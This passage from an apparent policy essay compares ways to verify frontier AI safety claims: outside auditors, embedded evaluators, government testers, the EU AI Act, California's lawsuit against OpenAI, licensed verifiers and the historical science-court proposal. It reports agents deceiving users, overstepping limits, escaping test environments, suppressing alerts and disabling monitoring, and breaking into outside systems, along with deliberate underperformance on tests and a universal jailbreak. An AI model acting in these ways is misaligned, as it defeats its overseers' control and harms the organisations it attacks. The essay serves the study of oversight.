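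Payment must not depend on the findings. Even then, an auditor who hopes for more work from the same company has a reason to be lenient. Under the proposal, auditing firms should therefore not rely on one client for a material share of their income. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may need a higher limit. Firms would also have to keep auditing separate from consulting. At Level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

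Readers also need to know the conditions under which an evaluator worked. This is the purpose of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to it. As Brundage and colleagues describe the standard, evaluators must disclose:

- who they are;
- what they examined;
- what limits they faced on access;
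- what limits they faced on publication;
- any potential conflict of interest, including financial dependence.

An evaluator's finding that a model shows no sign of being able to help with cyberattacks is worth much less if the company never let the evaluator switch off the model's safeguards, or could veto the report. Unless these conditions are disclosed, readers won't know to discount the finding. System cards have sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them, so nobody could ask the testers what they had been able to see.

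### The proposal for embedded assessments

A model can do damage before its developer releases it, as the summer's break-ins showed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) argues that outsiders can judge this danger properly only if they see how a company uses AI internally. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. In the first such assessment of a frontier developer, in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

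Hosting evaluators on site can be safer for a company than giving them remote access, which requires credentials that work over the internet and that thieves can steal. On site, the company can supply the computers, supervise the work and check what leaves the building. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. A company can also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a time after they leave. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators might be less likely than employees to carry secrets to a rival.

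Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that the company and the evaluators should settle beforehand.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on those agents; alignment of models | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
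| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
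| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

At a minimum, evaluators would check the model's alignment, meaning whether it shows tendencies such as deception at any stage of development or use, and whether current ways of preventing them will work on stronger models. They would examine what agents can access inside the company and test the restrictions by trying to break through them. They would also check whether the company monitors the agents' most consequential actions, and whether somebody reviews the alarms in time to prevent harm.

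Each quarterly report would give the scope, findings, evidence and main uncertainties, and list the recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would see the report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any removal affected the conclusions.

A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company would publish a plan listing the recommendations it would adopt. As the practice matured, evaluators would also alert a government body as a last resort.

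A company that volunteers to host embedded evaluators takes a legal risk that its rivals can avoid. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an embedded evaluator's notes could be subject to a similar order. Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections, including an exit clause that would let the company withdraw before the evaluators publish. The clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would also undo much of the benefit, because readers would see only the assessments that companies were willing to tolerate.

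### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the fullest example of outside evaluation so far. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

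METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, released in May. The companies had no right to approve that report as a whole, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies saw a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

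The analysis considers means, motive and opportunity, as a criminal investigation would. To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

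The evidence on motive came largely from real misbehaviour. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

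METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and ran a second exercise from August to October.

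No single developer could have produced this report, because none would have seen the other three companies' internal models. But the terms were generous to the companies. Any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

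METR disclosed all this itself and explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It still needs the companies' permission to examine their models.

A later METR investigation shows that redactions can also remove central evidence. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's own contribution to research at Anthropic probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the process down. METR told readers that some of the findings behind its conclusions were missing. That warning was useful, but readers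 still could not check whether the conclusions followed.

### Too few people, too little time

Few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to take staff off research and testing models before release. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, accrediting auditors and letting specialist groups work alongside large accounting or security firms. These measures could considerably increase the supply of evaluators and auditors, but it would take time.

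A Level 1 audit may also last only three weeks, and its findings can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the model. Continuous embedded assessment would largely solve this problem but worsen the shortage of people. One compromise is to keep a small team at each leading developer and call in specialists after an incident or a major change. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to have independent researchers lead the investigation of serious incidents, or at least review it in depth, and to let them run the models involved and study the training data.

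The methods are also immature. There are no generally accepted criteria for auditing a frontier developer. The results of an attack on a model's safeguards depend on the attacker's skill, and a model may deliberately perform badly in a test. Developers' own tests have the same problems, so these are not a good reason to leave the judgement to developers. A second tester may notice an error that the first missed, as METR did with Anthropic's survey.

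A more troubling risk is that an outsider's approval will make weak evidence look strong. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", because the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Evaluators can reduce this risk by clearly stating their level of assurance, though companies are unlikely to emphasize the limitations in their advertising.

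Evaluators can also cause harm. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Irregular, a firm that tests models for developers, mistakenly gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access during hacking tests. Anthropic's models then broke into the systems of three organisations. Outsiders who handle dangerous models evidently need to meet the same safety standards as the developers.

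### A small and connected community

Other critics worry about who the evaluators are. Much of their community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), one of the field's main funders, has roots in the same movement. The research community is also small. Four people, including Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper, co-wrote both the auditing proposal and the embedded-assessment proposal. Brundage's 47 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted the proposal.

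Critics fear that outside evaluators will be too ready to find signs of catastrophe, or too reluctant to embarrass friends at the companies. METR's record does not fit the first worry very well. It concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic. The second worry is harder to dismiss, because METR admits that its relationships with companies influenced what it wrote.

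Shared beliefs may also influence what evaluators choose to study. METR's report concerns rogue agents, and the minimum coverage for embedded assessments includes only companies' internal use of AI. Neither would reveal that a model gives bad medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly. An evaluator can answer its chosen question honestly and still neglect one that matters more to other people. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Recruiting from universities and established professions would bring in people with other priorities.

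### Whether companies act on the findings

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, has pointed out that evaluators cannot force companies to make changes. An evaluator may find a dangerous flaw and explain it well, and the company may still release the model.

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of what companies do after outside evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

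For the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the researchers searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings (86%). They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

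The 86% figure may overstate how many warnings companies ignored, because it counts a company as not responding if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States who found problems that developers fixed before release. Casper helped write both proposals for more outside scrutiny, so he is hardly neutral, but his counting rules are explicit enough for others to challenge.

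The Belfer Center figures show that outsiders usually cannot tell whether an evaluation made any difference. Companies could correct this with little effort by answering each serious finding in public, with sensitive details removed. The quarterly reports and published response plans that Charnock and colleagues recommend would make such answers routine, but only at companies that agreed to publish them.

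A company may answer every finding and still reject the evaluator's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report on Anthropic alongside the company's policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But Anthropic's executives decide whether the company has crossed it, and they are free to disagree with her. The compulsory external review and the promises to delay depend on their decision.

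## The case for regulators, government testers and courts

A regulator in Cotra's position could have ordered Anthropic to hand over more evidence and, if the law allowed it, to act on the conclusion. The case for public authorities starts from this power to compel, because a company can refuse or end an arrangement with an outside evaluator but cannot opt out of the law.

A public agency that restricts a product normally has to give written reasons, and the company can ask a court to overturn the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also records its reasons, but nobody outside the company can appeal against its rulings.

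Voters can remove the politicians who appoint regulators and set their powers. This matters most when the dispute is about whether a risk is acceptable, which more testing cannot settle. A legislature can decide how much risk a company may impose on people when it is impossible to ask all of them for consent, and those people can vote against its members if they disagree.

Few public bodies have all these strengths. Government testers measure what a model can do but can rarely order its developer to change anything. Regulators can give orders, and courts can settle disputed facts using evidence that both sides must disclose. Several American states are also trying a hybrid in which they approve private organisations to do the checking.

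### Government testers and GPT-5.5

The best-known government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Leading developers let both test some models before release.

In April 2026 AISI found that OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI released a version to the general public anyway, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. AISI's experts also tested those safeguards and within six hours found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats them for dangerous requests in general.

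OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final version. Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Hashim objected that official testers could not finish checking and that the company had no obligation to listen to them. He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he accepted that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI's monitoring of users added some protection.

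AISI found a serious weakness in less than a working day, which is evidence against the view that governments lack the skill to test AI. But it lacked the authority to delay the release until it had tested the fix.

Testers who depend on permission may also get uneven access. That month, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly had no access to Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model with similar hacking abilities. AISI did have access, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model.

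A developer may show more to testers who cannot fine it, and its engineers may speak more freely to them. This is a reason to keep the testing institute separate from the regulator, but somebody still needs the power to act when the testers find a problem or cannot finish their work.

### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission has had that kind of power since 2 August 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) calls the European Union's AI Act the most comprehensive law on AI governance. Under the Act, EU representatives work with a panel of independent experts and an advisory group from businesses and nonprofits.

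The Commission chooses the members of the scientific panel for their technical expertise, and they must be independent of companies that provide AI. Article 90 of the Act allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can do this when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. Each alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

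After an alert, the Commission may open an inquiry. It can demand documents and other information from the developer. If these don't establish whether the developer is following the rules, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, and demand access through an API or to the source code.

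The Commission needs stronger evidence to take stronger measures. Suspicion is enough for an alert, but the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn from the market. A developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

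With these powers, an authority in AISI's position could have insisted on testing GPT-5.5's final safeguards. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so GPT-5.5 could have been on sale during the evaluation. The scientific panel also cannot force the Commission to respond to an alert.

The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models during a test, so the Act might not have covered the decisions that led to the break-in.

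### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to reach those decisions with much older laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of the people of the state. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community.

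Bonta had already demanded evidence from OpenAI through a subpoena served on 1 October, as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents involving the company (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. Even if OpenAI is right, the dispute shows that a subpoena does not automatically produce all the evidence, and the authority may have to go to court to get the rest.

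The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means that the state believes them to be true but has not yet proved them. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out that the much-quoted figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself and did not refer to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

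| Statement | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Both sides agree |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI told it so |
| The break-in was "entirely foreseeable" | The state's allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state's allegation, which OpenAI denies |
| OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance | A legal question that no court has decided |

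A court can turn some of these allegations into findings. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. At the trial, lawyers cross-examine the other side's witnesses in front of the judge or jury.

This could matter a great deal for the allegation that the break-in was foreseeable. The state says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment. Ignoring a warning is much worse than missing it, and an outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's published reports which happened. Internal messages might show who saw an alert and what they did. OpenAI's lawyers could ask the state's experts whether a competent company would have understood the alert at the time.

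OpenAI has publicly replied that the state singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This has some support, since Johnson notes that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be careless, and a court can hear evidence on how common this one is and whether it is careless.

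In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said that discovery could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow added that this depends on the case not being settled before trial. A settlement could change OpenAI's conduct without revealing to the public what its staff knew. Courts can also keep trade secrets sealed.

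If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to improve its safeguards and give up profits from any unlawful conduct. The state also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

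The suit may punish candour. Bonta relies heavily on facts that OpenAI disclosed. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), these include OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In response, other developers might investigate less or write less down. A legal duty to report serious incidents, with heavier penalties for hiding them, would reduce this temptation.

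### Private verifiers with a state licence

A government can decide who is qualified to test AI systems rather than run every test itself. It can leave the testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess whether a system meets specified criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues review this approach in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The table draws on their comparison of American laws and bills as they stood in October 2026.

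| Measure | Who approves the verifiers | Who must undergo a check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Nobody; the scheme is voluntary | Enacted September 2026; organisations to obtain approval by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the same agency | Nobody; the law concerns the auditors | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 |
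| Illinois SB 315 | No authority specified, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies | Large frontier developers, every year | Enacted July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | The Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Introduced in Congress July 2026 |

SB 813 offers organisations official recognition if they can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. This could help buyers tell a serious verifier from a firm that sells certificates without checking properly. But the bill doesn't require developers to use a verifier. Illinois, by contrast, made audits compulsory before anyone had set up a system for approving auditors.

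Approving verifiers is different from choosing one for a particular audit. Kalkar and colleagues do not mention any rule in the four measures that would have a public body assign a verifier to a company or pay the verifier. They say frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations, and want new legislation to change this. Illinois' requirement of financial independence may limit the problem, depending on how strictly the state interprets it. If an auditor could not take any money from the company, somebody else would have to pay.

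A verifier's verdict changes little by itself, since none of the four measures, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, lets a verifier block a release. They support this limit and argue that a verifier's findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to act on. Connecticut has tried to give findings more weight. Its pilot scheme, enacted in May 2026, allows the state to approve up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for a lenient verifier.

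A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license verifiers to audit frontier models twice a year. The draft would also protect the verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might risk declaring a powerful model safe. But the draft would also shield verifiers that were merely careless from lawsuits, so any discipline would have to come from CAISI.

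### The warning about capture

Kalkar and colleagues worry that governments are adopting verification faster than they are designing it. They warn that a legal mandate without well-designed institutions leaves oversight open to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Without taking bribes or lying, a captured verifier might accept the developer's choice of questions, test only what the developer makes easy to test and soften its wording in the hope of being hired again.

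Kalkar and colleagues think developers already have too much influence over the questions verifiers ask. They argue that American laws and bills implicitly build verification around frontier companies and treat safety mainly as preventing catastrophes. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. To qualify, an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model would have to threaten at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An honest verifier working under such a law could still never examine whether a tutoring program misleads children or a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants.

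The proposed remedy divides the work so that no organization both makes the rules and checks compliance with them. Legislators would decide which uses of AI need verification, and a standards body would set the criteria. A designation body would approve verifiers and inspect their work, but would not evaluate any AI itself. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, which a separately governed administrator would use to hire a suitable verifier for each case. The company could object to the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

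The verifier would write down its questions, its methods and the evidence it needed before testing began. If the company refused to provide something, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by withholding information. Each finding would apply only to one version of a system in one use, so an updated model would need a new review.

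The pooled fund addresses a failure that Kalkar and colleagues see in credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. A fund would stop companies from shopping around for verifiers. But it would also let one administrator choose every verifier, which would give the industry a strong reason to influence that administrator. Kalkar and colleagues propose published rules, an allocation committee with fixed terms and annual audits of the fund, which would make capture harder to hide.

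They acknowledge that most of this system does not exist yet. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from a larger market for verification. But such organisations would also lose some business, because the plan would prevent a verifier from selling advice to the companies it evaluates.

### Whether officials know enough and act fast enough

Officials can be too trusting. In 2022 Toronto used a prediction tool to decide when high levels of bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming, and the tool's developer claimed it was 90% accurate. The California Assembly committee recounts that on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open because of the tool's mistakes, and that officials never overrode it. The city had the legal authority to check the developer's claim and to close the beaches whatever the tool predicted, but it didn't use that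 authority.

Authority can also fail when a private company holds the data. Kalkar and colleagues describe an audit of an automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency depended on outside developers for its data and could not give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely information, which impeded later audits. Michigan might have avoided this by writing the auditor's right to the data into the developers' contract.

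Governments can buy or borrow expertise more easily than companies can acquire public authority. The EU can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their trials, but the agency still decides whether a drug may go on sale. AI companies could fund a technically strong regulator in the same way. Their fees would need to be compulsory so that a company could not withdraw its money after an unwelcome decision.

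The slowness of regulators and courts is a harder problem. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a company could release six between annual audits in Illinois. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is fairly quick for a case of this kind. But OpenAI had released Astra by then, four weeks before Bonta served his October subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

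The delay matters less if the authority can take provisional steps. A regulator could require a developer to keep its strongest safeguards in place during an evaluation, then lift the order if the evaluators found nothing wrong. A court can sometimes grant a temporary order before trial. Developers would reasonably object that a mistaken order could delay them by months in a competitive market, so the authority should have to renew any order at short intervals and explain why it still needs more time. A lawsuit would still be a poor way to decide whether to release a model next week, but a slow and careful finding about one incident can still influence how every developer tests its models afterward.

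### Political pressure and the industry's money

In April 2026 the Department of Commerce reportedly planned to appoint Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. It reversed the decision during his onboarding. Transformer reported that the job would go instead to Chris Fall, a former director of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Whatever the reason, a testing institute is vulnerable if a department can change its leadership so abruptly. Fixed terms, and dismissal only for stated causes, would give a director more freedom to publish an inconvenient result.

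Governments also have other dealings with the companies they test. That same month the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain, while President Trump said a deal for military use of the company's models was "possible". If CAISI had then published an assessment of an Anthropic model, some readers would have attributed harsh findings to retaliation, or glowing ones to the government's interest in a deal. The institute can answer such suspicions only by showing enough of its evidence and methods for others to check its findings.

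Elected officials have political interests. A few days after filing his suit, Bonta told readers of his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", Reuters reported in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. He had not yet proved this. A prosecutor who campaigns on an allegation may find it hard to drop later, which is a good reason to have a court decide whether it is true.

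The most serious conflict of interest is probably economic. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cited a report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. That gives the state a reason to treat both companies leniently. At the federal level, the Trump administration promotes American AI and relies on the voluntary White House Accord to oversee it.

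California sued OpenAI anyway. Its attorney general is elected separately from the governor and does not have to balance the budget. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in. When several authorities can investigate, a company has to win over all of them, and an official who goes easy on it risks embarrassment if another state finds a problem. Companies complain, with some justification, that different states may make conflicting demands. But a single national authority would be easier to capture. The federal draft that would put CAISI in charge of licensing verifiers would also override some state AI laws.

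## The case for a separate body that finds facts and nothing else

A regulator usually decides both what a company did and how to respond, and the response it prefers can distort how it reads the evidence. One remedy is to give the fact-finding to people who have no say in the response. They would publish what the evidence shows and which questions it leaves open, and leave the decision about how to respond to regulators, legislators or voters.

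The best-known design for such a body is the science court, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the journal *Science* in 1967. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the proposal to Kantrowitz's worry about "mixed decisions", which depend on both new science and moral or political choices. Governments often have to make these decisions before scientists agree. They usually took the scientific questions to advisory committees, but Kantrowitz objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public.

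Kantrowitz called his alternative the Institution for Scientific Judgment. A journalist coined the shorter name, "science court", in a mocking article, according to *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993). Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had independently proposed a similar procedure and later helped Kantrowitz develop his, thought the name did lasting damage because it reminded people of Galileo's trial.

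### How the court would work

Kantrowitz's 1967 article had three principles: separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges. The following year he chaired a task force for President Gerald Ford's administration that worked out the details. The procedure had six steps:

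1. The organisers choose a question of fact on which a pending government decision depends. Kantrowitz thought the court would suit large but specific questions, such as whether supersonic airliners would harm the ozone layer.
2. Interested groups apply to argue each side, and the court selects the advocates much as a government agency selects contractors.
3. The court appoints at least three judges, who are capable scientists from neighbouring fields with no connection to the dispute.
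4. The advocates list their factual claims and say which of the other side's claims they accept. The accepted claims are already a useful result, before anyone has argued in front of the judges.
5. At a public hearing, the advocates present evidence on the remaining claims and cross-examine each other.
6. The judges publish a statement of what both sides accept, what the judges conclude about the disputed claims, and where the evidence is too weak for any conclusion.

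The statement would have no legal force. According to Martin's *Proposed "Science Court"* (1977), the court would neither decide on public action nor recommend any. Mazur explained this limit in 1973 with the example of nuclear power. Scientific judges might be able to say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but they have no special authority to say how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity.

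A science court for AI could hear claims about capabilities and many claims about risks, but not claims about what is acceptable. It could rule on whether a model can break into a hardened browser, and perhaps on how much the model would help real attackers, but not on whether the developer should release the model.

### Protecting science and democracy

In the 1970s, hundreds of scientists signed a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power, and on another day hundreds signed one in favour. Readers learned little about the evidence from either. Mazur recalls that technical experts came to seem no more reliable than psychiatrists testifying for opposite sides in a trial. Kantrowitz thought scientists had let their political and moral views interfere with their work, and he wanted the quality of the evidence to matter more than the eminence of the person presenting it. An advocate who presents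 a preference as a finding should have trouble defending it under cross-examination.

The democratic argument is that the court would limit the power of both scientists and politicians. It would stop scientists from using their expertise to settle a political choice, and its published statement would show how much the science had left open, so politicians could not blame the scientists for that choice. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* adds that open debate exposes the hidden assumptions in scientific advice and lets opposition parties offer informed alternatives to a government's policy.

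Both arguments apply to AI. OpenAI's advisory group judges what a model can do and also whether the safeguards are good enough, so readers of its conclusions may struggle to tell the evidence from the company's tolerance for risk. A body with no power to recommend a release or a pause would at least have to present the evidence separately. Its members would still have opinions about AI and could guess how others would use their findings, which is why Kantrowitz also wanted cross-examination and publication.

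### The Minnesota power line

The idea gained support quickly. In September 1976 about 250 people met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the task force's plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, came to endorse a trial there. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations supported an experiment, and both candidates in the 1976 presidential election had backed the principle. But Jimmy Carter's administration, which replaced Gerald Ford's, had other priorities, and the plans for a full trial faded.

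The best remaining chance to try a science court was a dispute in Minnesota over a high-voltage line that two power cooperatives wanted to run across the west-central part of the state. Farmers opposed the line at government hearings and in court, and turned to more confrontational methods when those failed, according to MinnPost (2020). In 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A mediator began negotiating with the utilities and the line's opponents, but the two sides never agreed on a procedure, and the attempt was over by the spring of 1978.

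At least some of the protesters liked the idea of a science court. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* describes a December 1977 special edition of the protesters' newsletter, with articles that encouraged both a science court and a halt to construction. The farmers had good reason to want both, since a finding would be much less useful to them once the line was built.

Their interest fits a pattern that Mazur saw whenever he and his colleagues tried something like a science court. The side that was losing the policy dispute wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded, because a hearing could only threaten its position. He concluded that such disputes are mainly political once they reach the public arena. The Minnesota dispute became political too. *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980) was written by a farmer whom the authorities had jailed during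 the protests. She and the physicist Mike Casper ran against Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary and won 20% of the vote. Casper appears to be the same Barry M. Casper who had criticised the science court in *Science* two years earlier.

Critics treated Minnesota as proof that a science court would never work. Kantrowitz replied that the court had never sat there, and he pointed to two other cases. In a dispute over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, the threat of a science court brought the parties together to discuss the evidence, and professional societies changed their recommendation. The predecessor of the US Department of Energy had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

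Minnesota did not test the hearing itself, as Kantrowitz rightly said, but a procedure that needs both sides' consent has a serious defect if the stronger side can usually do better by refusing. Kantrowitz blamed Washington for the wider failure, saying that politicians and scientists said they supported new procedures but did not want an institution that "might not be easy to control". Mazur also thought the need had come to seem less urgent, because the protest movements of the 1970s had become established lobby groups that worked with government.

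An AI developer is usually in the position of the Minnesota utilities. It can release its model unless somebody stops it, so it has little to gain from a hearing. It also holds most of the evidence, so a science court for AI would need either its own legal power to demand records and access to models or a regulator that could demand them on its behalf, neither of which Kantrowitz's version had.

### Objections at the time

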